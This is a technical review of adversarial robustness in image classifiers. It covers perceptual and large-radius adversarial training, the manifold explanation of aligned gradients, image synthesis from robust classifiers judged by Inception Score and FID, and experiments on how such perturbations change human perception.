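Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS, a distance closer to human vision. LPIPS passes two pictures through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's normalised internal activations are. To check LPIPS against human judgement, they showed people pairs of original and attacked pictures, one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at several strengths, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with average LPIPS distance.

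Perceptual adversarial training solves the same nested optimisation problem as ordinary adversarial training but limits the perturbation by LPIPS distance. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the resulting network classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all of five attacks (l2, l-infinity, bending, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression), none of which was used in training. Networks trained against l2 and l-infinity attacks scored 12.3% and 0.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gain to LPIPS distances being similar for attacks that people notice about equally often. The pixel norms of those attacks differ so much that a norm ball containing all of them would have to be huge.

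Adversarial examples also exist inside the new ball. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, limited by LPIPS distance, cut the same network's accuracy to 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues added their variation penalty to perceptual training and raised accuracy under this attack from 9.8% to 30.8%. Accuracy under the combined l2, l-infinity, bending and recolouring attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

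Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, doubt that LPIPS is the main source of the benefit. Their training attack has no fixed radius and maximises the loss minus a penalty proportional to the perturbation's l2 size, so confidently classified pictures get large perturbations and confidently misclassified ones get almost none. When the methods were tuned to similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, theirs had an average accuracy under unseen attacks 5.9% higher than the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% higher on the ImageNet subset.

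*Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports that networks rated robust under AutoAttack fail against a much weaker attack once its perturbation is slightly transformed. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) points out that perceptual distances can also be attacked, because they are neural networks. It proposes rating a perturbation by how far it moves a picture towards training pictures of other classes, so that noise and blur are rated safer than a change of the same norm that alters the class.

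### Training with a larger radius

Training may stall if the radius is too large, so a classifier cannot always be trained directly at the distance one cares about. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that on MNIST the training loss stopped falling for l-infinity radii above about 0.35. Changing the network design, optimiser or learning rate did not help, but starting from a network already robust at a smaller radius and training it for five more passes through the data at the larger one did. A network taken from 0.3 to 0.4 this way reached 90% accuracy at 0.4, compared with 15% for one trained only at 0.3.

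To find out why, the team measured the loss along a straight line from the starting parameters to the final ones. From a random start, the loss was roughly bowl-shaped for small radii but not for large ones, so at large radii gradient steps may never reach the good solution. From a robust start, it was roughly bowl-shaped even at the large radius. Raising the radius gradually from zero also worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10.

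The CIFAR-10 figures, under 200 steps of PGD, show what the larger radius costs:

| l-infinity training radius | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Much of the gain at 16/255 may come from giving up accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Addepalli and colleagues tuned the methods to about 80% accuracy on unaltered pictures, the remedy had 17.8% accuracy at 16/255 under a stronger attack, compared with 18.2% for plain adversarial training.

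Training at large radii can also make a network seem more robust than it is. On MNIST, a network whose training radius was raised from 0.3 to 0.5 seemed to keep 80% accuracy at 0.5, even though an attacker can turn every digit the same grey at that size. More thorough attacks lowered the accuracy to 30%, and then to between 14% and 20%. The 90% accuracy at 0.4 held up under the same attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered digits that a change of that size can make the original label wrong.

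Some of the loss is unavoidable even with perfect training. Shaeiri and colleagues analysed two classes that form Gaussian clouds of standard deviation σ, with centres a distance D apart. Under l2 perturbations of size ε, the lowest possible error rate is

Φ((2ε − D) / 2σ)

With D = 4 and σ = 1, this error rate is 2.3% without attack, 16% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. When ε is half the distance between the centres, no classifier does better than guessing.

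With standard methods, training at a larger radius may not improve robustness even at that radius. Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255 instead of 8/255. With plain adversarial training, accuracy under attack at 16/255 rose from 15.77% to 26.73%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. With TRADES, both fell, from 19.27% to 10.10% under attack at 16/255 and from 80.53% to 75.30% on unaltered pictures.

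Addepalli and colleagues blame wrong labels. In their example, a picture of a frog perturbed by 16/255 looks partly like a deer but is still labelled "frog" in training. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks used in training create invalid pictures.

### Letting the label change during training

One way to avoid the problem is to train the network to have low confidence outside the training radius. Addepalli and colleagues instead let the network's prediction change as the image changes. Their method gradually raises the radius to 16/255. Up to 12/255, it treats every perturbation as harmless and trains the network to make the same prediction as on the original image. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of perturbed image.

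One kind of training picture comes from an ordinary gradient attack, which on a robust network tends to add features of another class. The training target for these pictures is a mixture of the network's prediction on the original and its prediction on a more strongly perturbed version, so a frog that is turning into a deer may get a target between the two classes. The other kind comes from an attack that raises the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance small. These pictures should still look like the original to people, and the network has to keep its prediction.

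The team tested the result at 16/255 mainly with two attacks that do not follow gradients, because these tend not to change the label a human would give the image. With a large network, accuracy under these attacks was 35.31%, compared with 30.87% for the best earlier method that used no extra data. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 also rose, from 56.17% to 58.04%, and accuracy without attack stayed at about 85%.

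Removing both the mixed targets and the LPIPS term on a smaller network lowered accuracy without attack from 80.24% to 77.16%, but raised accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.73% to 24.93%. The rise is not clearly an improvement, because gradient attacks of this size change the true class of some images, while the test still counts the original label as correct.

The method has no human labels, so it trains on the network's own predictions. If the network wrongly predicts a deer, training reinforces the mistake. The gains were larger on high-contrast pictures, where the old label is more likely to still be correct, which is somewhat reassuring.

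## Why gradients stay meaningful outside the radius

Robust networks lose most of their accuracy within a few multiples of the training radius, but Santurkar and colleagues found that following the gradients still produced pictures of the chosen class when the search was allowed to go much further. Training never perturbs images that far, so something else must keep the gradients meaningful. Srinivas and colleagues try to explain this by where photographs lie in pixel space.

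### The data manifold

A film of a goldfinch slowly turning its head traces a smooth curve through pixel space, where each frame is a point. If the light, distance and background also vary, the curve widens into a surface of many dimensions. The data manifold is an idealised surface of this kind that contains all realistic pictures and has far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

The tangent space at each picture is the flat space that touches the manifold there, as a tabletop touches a ball resting on it. A small step within the tangent space might turn the bird's head slightly. A step at right angles to it makes the picture unrealistic, for example by adding static.

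The true manifold is unknown, so Srinivas and colleagues estimated its tangent spaces on CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. They used 128 numbers, so each estimated tangent space has 128 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for the full pixel space. A random direction has about 4% of its squared length inside the tangent space.

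Let f(x) be the score for one class and P the projection onto the tangent space at x. The gradient ∇f then splits into a part along the manifold, P∇f, and a part at right angles to it. On-manifold gradient alignment means that the second part is small:

‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ

Relative off-manifold robustness means that random noise changes the score little when only its off-manifold part remains:

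E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

Here u is the noise and u_off = u − Pu. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two fractions become equal for Gaussian noise as its standard deviation σ approaches zero. A tiny change u alters the score by ∇f · u, and the average square of that alteration is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. For off-manifold noise, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing one average by the other cancels σ² and leaves the first fraction.

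The theorem therefore applies only in the immediate surroundings of a given picture. With larger noise, the score no longer changes in proportion to the step, and the manifold may bend back into the noise's path. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the relation to hold some way beyond those surroundings, but they do not prove it.

### An example with two pixel values

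Suppose pictures have only two values, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in every real picture. The manifold is then the horizontal axis. Take the classifier

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The function's gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Its squared length is 25, of which 16 comes from the component off the manifold, so the first fraction is 16/25, or 0.64. Noise of standard deviation σ in both values changes the score by 25σ² in mean square. The vertical part of the noise alone changes it by 16σ², so the ratio is again 0.64. Because the function is linear and the manifold is straight, the two fractions match here for noise of any size.

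Suppose all real pictures lie on the x₁ axis and the classifier is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. A gradient step of length 1 moves a picture 0.6 along the axis and 0.8 away from it. The score rises by 5, and 3.2 of that comes from moving off the axis. The classifier f(x) = 3x₁ gives every real picture the same score, but its gradient lies entirely along the axis. Ordinary training doesn't favour this second classifier, because x₂ is zero in every training example.

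*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) credits Srinivas and Fleuret with showing in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. It adds that robust classifiers resist this, because the attack used in training depends on the gradients. But one can still alter the gradients of a robust classifier's logits to some extent, because adding the same function of the picture to every logit changes no probability, and so changes neither the ordinary nor the adversarial loss. This seems to matter little in practice, since Srinivas and colleagues measured logit gradients in robust networks and still found them aligned.

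### Why a robustness penalty favours the manifold

One simple form of robust training adds λ‖∇f‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, let the real pictures lie at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, with target scores of 3 and −3. For a classifier w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, training then minimises

(w₁ − 3)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Only the penalty contains w₂, so any positive λ drives that weight to zero. The other weight settles at 3/(1 + λ), which is 2.73 for λ = 0.1 and 1.5 for λ = 1. At λ = 9 it is only 0.3, and the classifier barely responds even to changes between real pictures.

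Srinivas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks. The penalty applies equally to sensitivity in every direction, but only reducing sensitivity along the manifold lowers accuracy, because the classifier uses it to tell real pictures apart. Adversarial training has a similar effect at small l2 radii, because the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient. Off-manifold sensitivity should therefore fall first, and accuracy should drop once sensitivity along the manifold falls too.

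This explanation assumes that a network can adjust its responses to on-manifold and off-manifold changes separately, although both depend on the same parameters. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that adversarial examples with large off-manifold components can distort the boundary between classes, and that using the tangent space to guide training raised accuracy on unaltered pictures without reducing robustness. In practice, off-manifold robustness may therefore come with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

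### Three regimes of robustness

To test the prediction, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using four kinds of robust training at many strengths: a gradient penalty, a penalty on the response to random noise, randomised smoothing and l2 adversarial training. They then added fixed-size noise to images, either within the estimated tangent space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the networks' outputs changed.

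The team also measured perceptual alignment by using LPIPS to compare the classifier's gradient with the direction in which pictures become more probable, treating both as images. They estimated this direction as (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², where D(x, σ) is the cleaner picture that a diffusion model produces from a noisy picture x. Diffusion researchers call this direction the score, but it is unrelated to a classifier's score. On CIFAR-10, the main comparison summed the gradients of all ten logits and used a diffusion model without class labels. Repeating it with single-class gradients and a class-specific diffusion model gave the same pattern.

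The results fall into three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along it | Accuracy | Similarity to diffusion direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High, falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned | Lower than along the manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Drops sharply | Declining |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each class its true probability. Srinivas and colleagues proved that this classifier's gradient lies along the manifold and is zero on any part of a picture that carries no information about the label. In a supporting experiment, they placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for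 the adversarially trained network.

Excessive training makes a network insensitive to the changes that turn one class into another. Its gradients are then less related to the class and resemble the diffusion direction less. Similarity rose, peaked and declined with different training methods on CIFAR-10, and with adversarial training on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, the team tested only existing robust networks, and similarity was still rising with the training radius.

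The decline is good evidence that more robustness doesn't always mean better gradients. The exact position of the peak is less certain, because LPIPS was designed for comparing pictures and nobody asked people to judge the gradients. The diffusion direction is also only a stand-in for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which is unavailable.

### What a larger training radius buys

Increasing the training radius can improve alignment up to the peak and reduce it after that, which may reconcile some seemingly conflicting findings. Shaeiri and colleagues reported that networks trained on larger perturbations had more interpretable gradients, which fits the rising part of the curve. Santurkar and colleagues got almost the same images from CIFAR-10 networks trained at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, as expected near a broad peak. The CIFAR-10 network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained on perturbations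 up to 32/255 is probably past the peak, because its accuracy on unaltered pictures is low.

Alignment can also appear with very little robustness. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues in which training against a weak attack gave aligned gradients but little or no protection from stronger attacks. The definitions allow this because they limit only the proportion of the gradient that lies off the manifold. In the two-value example, f(x) = 300x₁ has a perfectly aligned gradient, yet changing x₁ by 0.01 changes the score by 3.

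A robust accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to alignment. Broader measures of human likeness are also only loosely related to robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) evaluated models on 106 benchmarks and found that average similarity to neural data explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy, and similarity to human behaviour 7.1%.

### Tests on larger networks and faces

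Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the penalty argument on full-size ImageNet. They trained a Swin Transformer without adversarial examples, penalising the length of the loss gradient at unaltered photographs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network. The gradients of both networks looked alike and followed the edges in the photograph.

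This experiment also shows that a constraint at single points can affect a network's behaviour outside the radius. The penalty acted only at the photographs themselves, but accuracy under PGD stayed within 10 points of the adversarially trained network's out to 32/255. The penalty worked only when the activation functions, the simple non-linear functions applied inside a network, were smooth. With the common ReLU function, whose slope jumps at zero, a ResNet-50 gained almost no robustness and lost much of its ordinary accuracy. A likely reason is that when slopes can jump, the gradient at a photograph is a poor guide to the gradient nearby.

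*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much of a gradient lies along a manifold. It studies attacks that reconstruct faces from a classifier's training data by raising the score for one person. An image generator keeps the search among realistic faces and supplies the manifold's tangent space. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto that space, which equals √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the off-manifold fraction. For a random direction it is about √(k/d), where k and d are the dimensions of the manifold and of pixel space.

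For ordinary classifiers, the cosine was only slightly above this random level. It stayed low throughout the search while the classifier's confidence rose steadily, so rising confidence does not show that the gradients have become aligned. When Peng and colleagues trained classifiers to have better-aligned gradients, the attacks recovered more about the people in the training data. This supports the idea that the part of the gradient along the manifold carries the useful information. But they aligned the gradients with a dedicated training term, so the experiment does not test whether adversarial training works the same way.

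### Rival explanations

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, doubt that the manifold is the right picture when training examples are few and far apart. They proved that, in this setting, the best classifier under a limit on gradient size has a gradient at each training point that is a multiple of that point. Much as in the two-value example, a gradient component at right angles to the training point has no effect on the output there, so ordinary training never removes it, but a penalty on the response to noise does.

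Under this account, a gradient could resemble a photograph without containing any information about the manifold, which is a good reason to be cautious about judging gradients by eye. But following a gradient that is just a multiple of the photograph only makes the photograph brighter or darker, so the account cannot explain how a dog acquires the features of a goldfinch. Walker and colleagues also found that this kind of alignment weakened on MNIST as they added more varied training examples.

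Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly and together these changes alter the one that matters, which would explain why the perturbation looks like noise. In small artificial models, adversarial training reduced this overlap. An indirect measure suggested the same in ImageNet ResNet-18 networks trained at l2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, but Gorton and Lewis could not change the overlap in real networks to test its effect on robustness.

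In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the weak ones. This is compatible with the manifold account, since a network could become insensitive to off-manifold changes by dropping fragile features. Neither paper measured whether gradients became better aligned with human perception, so neither explains the peak and decline.

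### From one gradient to a long path

The theorem covers only the first of gradient ascent's many steps, the one taken at the photograph. Even a tangent step leaves a curved manifold. On a circle of radius 10, a tangent step of length 1 ends 0.05 outside the circle, and one of length 10 ends 4.1 outside. Smaller steps reduce this error only if the gradient keeps turning with the manifold, which the theorem doesn't guarantee after the first step because the picture is no longer exactly on the manifold.

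Imperfect alignment adds to the drift. Suppose the off-manifold part of every gradient has 20% of the gradient's length, or 4% of its squared length. Over 100 steps of 0.4, these parts add up to a displacement of 8 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.8 if their directions are random. Srinivas and colleagues' theory does not determine which case is closer to the truth.

Few studies so far have measured gradients along the optimisation path. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that a robust classifier's gradients change little between neighbouring steps of a diffusion model, while a non-robust one's change a lot. However, steady gradients can still point in a bad direction. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Successive gradients were similarly consistent in adversarially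 trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

Off-manifold robustness also does not move a picture that has left the manifold back towards it. The ideal classifier in the two-value example, f(x) = 3x₁, ignores x₂, so it gives a point far above the axis the same score as the real picture directly below. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that the more robust a network is, the fewer dimensions there are in the set of pictures it confidently assigns to a class. A classifier that ignored every off-manifold direction would accept a set with as many dimensions as pixel space, so robust training must do more than the local theory describes.

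Staying on the manifold of realistic pictures would not be enough either, because adversarial examples also exist there, as Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. A search that follows the gradient from one point at a time can end at one even if it accounts for the manifold's shape.

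## Image synthesis at many times the training radius

Only experiments can show whether a robust classifier's gradients stay useful over a long optimisation. The main evidence comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who generated, repaired and edited pictures by using PGD to increase the class score. They trained one robust classifier per dataset, a ResNet-50 with standard settings, and showed randomly chosen results.

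### From a seed to a picture

To generate a picture of class y, the team drew a random starting picture x₀, called the seed, and searched around it for the picture x with the lowest loss for that class:

minimise L(x, y) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ B, where x₀ ~ N(μ, Σ)

B is the l2 search budget, and L is the cross-entropy loss. N(μ, Σ) is a Gaussian with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training pictures of that class. The covariance measures how each pair of pixel values varies together. The ascent always turns the same seed into the same picture, so all the variety comes from the seeds.

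A seed is in effect a random blend of photographs. Drawing one from this Gaussian is equivalent to taking the class's average picture and adding each training picture's deviation from it, multiplied by a small random weight. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 photographs, so the blend keeps the typical colours and broad layout but shows no distinct object. Seeds for 224 by 224 pictures are also blocky, because the team fitted the Gaussian to pictures shrunk to 56 by 56 and enlarged the seeds by repeating pixels. Shrinking the pictures reduced the full covariance matrix from about 23 billion entries to 89 million.

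PGD turned these blends into pictures of recognisable animals and objects, which the team calls diverse and realistic. The ImageNet classifier used to make them labels only 45% of photographs correctly, so even a classifier with mediocre accuracy can have useful gradients. The same procedure turned rough sketches of animals, drawn by a student with no art training, into detailed images.

### How far the pictures could move

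The table lists the l2 settings for each task. The last column is the number of steps times the step size, which is the longest path an image could take.

| Task | Training radius | Search budget | Budget ÷ radius | Steps × size | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, generation from seeds | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 60 × 0.5 | 30 |
| ImageNet, generation from seeds | 3 | 40 | 13 | 60 × 1 | 60 |
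| Restricted ImageNet, generation from seeds | 3.5 | 40 | 11 | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| Restricted ImageNet, photographs to a chosen class | 3.5 | 300 | 86 | 500 × 1 | 500 |
| ImageNet, photographs to a related class | 3 | 60 | 20 | 80 × 1 | 80 |
| Horses and zebras | 5 | 60 | 12 | 80 × 0.5 | 40 |
| Restricted ImageNet, filling in a missing patch | 3.5 | 21 | 6 | 720 × 0.1 | 72 |
| Restricted ImageNet, sharpening small pictures | 3.5 | 8 | 2.3 | 40 × 1 | 40 |

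For the last two tasks, the paper gives 0.1 and 1 as the number of steps and 720 and 40 as the step size. The table is based on the assumption that the paper swapped these two columns.

The largest possible distance between two pictures is about 388, but only a picture whose values are all 0 or 1 has another that far away. Every picture is within 194 of a uniform mid-grey one. If a picture's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the farthest possible picture is about 296 away, so the budget of 300 excludes nothing.

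On CIFAR-10, the real limit on distance is the number of steps. Sixty steps of 0.5 can move an image at most 30, and only if they all point the same way. The horse and zebra runs can't reach their budget of 60 either, because their steps add up to at most 40, which is 8 times the training radius.

The paper does not report how far the pictures moved. If every step were at right angles to all the earlier ones, a CIFAR-10 picture would end 0.5 × √60, or about 3.9, from its seed, which is nearly 8 times the training radius. On the same assumption, the ImageNet pictures would end 7.7 from their seeds (2.6 times the radius) and the 500-step pictures 22 from their photographs (6.4 times). The distances would be shorter if the steps partly cancelled and longer if they pointed in similar directions. The gradients therefore probably stay useful at several times the training radius, but ratios such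 as 60 and 86 are upper limits, and the pictures may never have come close to them.

For generation, the ratios also don't measure distance from real data, because adversarial training measures its radius from a training picture and the generation budget is measured from a seed. The seed is drawn from a Gaussian with the class's mean and covariance, so it lies about as far from a typical photograph of the class as two such photographs lie from each other. Across ImageNet, the typical distance between photographs is about 130, more than 40 times the training radius of 3. The distance is probably smaller within a class, and smaller again for blocky seeds, but generation still starts far outside the region that training covered. Optimisation may even bring the picture closer to real ones, so the runs that start from photographs are a more direct test of moving away from data.

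### Failures in repair and translation

Filling in a missing patch is known as inpainting. The team replaced a 60 by 60 patch with the picture's average colour, then raised the score of the correct class while penalising changes outside the patch:

minimise L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

Here x is the damaged picture, x′ is the repaired one, and m is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many repairs resembled the original. Some failures differed from the original but fitted the rest of the picture, while others looked plainly wrong to a human viewer. The paper shows examples of both kinds of failure but gives no count of either.

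The super-resolution results could be compared numerically with the original photographs. The team shrank pictures eightfold, enlarged them again and raised the score of the correct class. The results looked much sharper than those of bicubic interpolation, a standard enlargement method that uses no class information, but they were hardly closer to the originals, so the added detail was mostly plausible but not accurate. Their signal-to-noise ratio was 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for interpolation, which corresponds to typical errors of about 21.4 and 22.0 levels out of 255.

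To translate between two kinds of picture, such as horses and zebras, the team trained a classifier on just those two and altered each picture to raise the other kind's score. With classifiers trained using an l2 radius, this generally changed relevant features such as stripes. One classifier trained using an l-infinity radius appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and raising its "horse" score did not turn zebras into plausible horses.

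This failure comes from the training data, not from distance. If most of the horse photographs contain blue sky and most of the zebra photographs do not, the sky is a good cue for telling them apart. Adversarial training does not stop a classifier from using that cue, because blue sky is easy to see and survives small perturbations. A smaller search budget would not help, because the score already depends on the wrong feature in ordinary photographs. Santurkar and colleagues expect richer datasets to reduce the problem, since a classifier with many classes to separate can rely less on the background.

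### Two measures of image quality

Generated pictures have no original to compare them with. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score as an automatic substitute for human raters. Inception, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, gives each generated picture x a set of class probabilities p(y|x). With p(y) the average of these over all the pictures,

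Inception Score = exp( average over x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. The score is high when Inception labels each picture confidently and the labels cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000. With two equally common classes, it is 2 if Inception gives every label a probability of 100%, but about 1.4 if the probability is 90%.

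This score makes no comparison with real pictures, so Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated pictures through Inception and compares the activations in a late layer:

FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2(C Cᵣ)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the activations for generated pictures, mᵣ and Cᵣ are the same quantities for real pictures, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single activation, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower values are better. When Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage to photographs of faces, FID rose steadily, while the Inception Score did not track the damage reliably.

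Santurkar and colleagues compared their ImageNet pictures with those of BigGAN, then the leading generator, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The robust classifier's pictures had a better Inception Score (259.0 against 233.1) but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4).

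The two BigGAN figures come from different models at different resolutions:

| Source of pictures | Resolution | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 224 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN, score matched to real photographs | 256 | 233.1 | 9.3 |
| BigGAN, highest Inception Score | 256 | 291 | 25 |
| BigGAN-deep, score matched to real photographs | 128 | 166.5 | 7.4 |

Narrowing the range of BigGAN's random inputs improves image quality but reduces variety. For the 233.1 figure, Brock and colleagues chose the setting at which BigGAN's Inception Score matched that of real validation photographs. With less variety, BigGAN reached an Inception Score of 291 and an FID of 25, both better than the robust classifier's. The robust classifier's images also had a higher Inception Score than the real validation photographs, so the score cannot measure realism alone.

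Santurkar and colleagues attribute the conflicting scores to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples. A picture optimised against one network often gets a confident classification from another, so Inception's confidence rises even though the pictures were not optimised against it. GANs, by contrast, learn to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones, which should lower their FID.

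Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, had already shown how far optimisation can inflate the measure. They used gradient ascent on Inception's probabilities to reach a score of 986 from random images and 900 from a GAN's pictures, without making the GAN's pictures look any more natural. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) likewise warns that generating pictures with a gradient-based method inflates the Inception Score, and recommends comparing models by FID alone.

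The CIFAR-10 results fit the transfer explanation. The robust classifier's pictures scored only 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22 and the 11.2 of real training pictures. Inception classifies CIFAR-10 pictures using ImageNet's classes, and Barratt and Sharma found that its most common labels for them included "moving van" and "milk can". ImageNet has no class that exactly matches "deer", so features that raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's score for "deer" may add little to Inception's confidence. But nobody tested the explanation directly. Gradient ascent may also exaggerate visible features of a class, which would make almost any classifier more confident.

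FID has weaknesses too. It depends on what Inception detects, and *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) notes that calculating it from a limited number of pictures can bias it significantly. It is still the better guide here because it compares the generated pictures with real ones and penalises a lack of variety.

Gradient ascent on a robust classifier does not seem to lead inevitably to a poor FID. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a second task to adversarial training. They ran gradient ascent from unrelated images to raise a combined score based on all the logits, then trained the network to tell the results from real photographs. This corrects the network on pictures that ascent produces, which ordinary adversarial training never does. On 256 by 256 ImageNet pictures, their largest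 network matched the generative quality of VAR-d16, which builds pictures in successive stages, and beat the diffusion models ADM and LDM. Only a year earlier, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) had described networks that both classify and generate in this way as uncompetitive on real-world pictures.

### Smoothed networks and the noise level

Kaur and colleagues repeated the experiments with randomised smoothing to find out whether the effect depended on adversarial training. Their ImageNet network was trained only on pictures with added Gaussian noise. They took 300 steps of 0.7, which could cover a distance of up to 210, so here their budget of 40 could limit the search. At each step, they averaged the gradient of the class's logit over 20 noisy copies of the picture. The pictures again took on recognisable features of the chosen class, though those generated from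 seeds often lacked overall coherence, as with the overlapping solar dishes.

At a noise level σ of 0.25, ascent tended to scatter features of the class across the picture, while at 1.0 it tended to produce a single coherent object. Kaur and colleagues do not explain why, but strong noise may hide small details, so that only large shapes can raise the average score. More noise also lowers accuracy on photographs, so a less accurate classifier may produce better pictures.

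With σ = 0.5 and the sampling that Cohen and colleagues used, no certified radius can exceed about 1.9, so the search's budget of 40 is at least 21 times as large. A certified radius is small because it has to hold in the worst direction. Noise of that strength moves a 224 by 224 picture by about 194, nearly five times the budget. The network had therefore trained on pictures much further from photographs than the search could go, though only in random directions.

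Kaur and colleagues also tried a smoothed network whose training included adversarial examples. This training gives much higher certified accuracy, but they saw no large difference in the pictures' visual quality. Using more than 20 noisy copies per step also made little difference, although the pictures looked less developed with only one copy.

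## What people see as the budget grows

The Inception Score and FID both depend on a network's response to a picture, so they do not measure what people recognise in it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured this directly in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used PGD to alter photographs from Restricted ImageNet, following the gradients of four ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with l2 radii of 1, 3 and 10.

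The experiment concentrated on search budgets up to 30. A change of 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255. A change of this size is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures.

The 119 online raters saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. To allow for inattention, the team used pictures of a blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each rater answered at random. If that share is γ and the rater picks a class with frequency p̂, the corrected frequency is

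p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 5%, close to the average, a measured 60% becomes about 63%. At least half the raters needed no correction.

### Leaving the original class

In the first experiment, PGD lowered the probability of the correct class without targeting any other. With the radius-3 network and a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers did not name the original class. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Error rates were 13.4% with noise and 11.6% without, according to the supplement, which appeared under the paper's final title, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

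Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people at these budgets, although they easily fooled a second ordinary network. The radius-3 network's perturbations affected people more than the radius-1 network's did, and more than the radius-10 network's did at any given budget.

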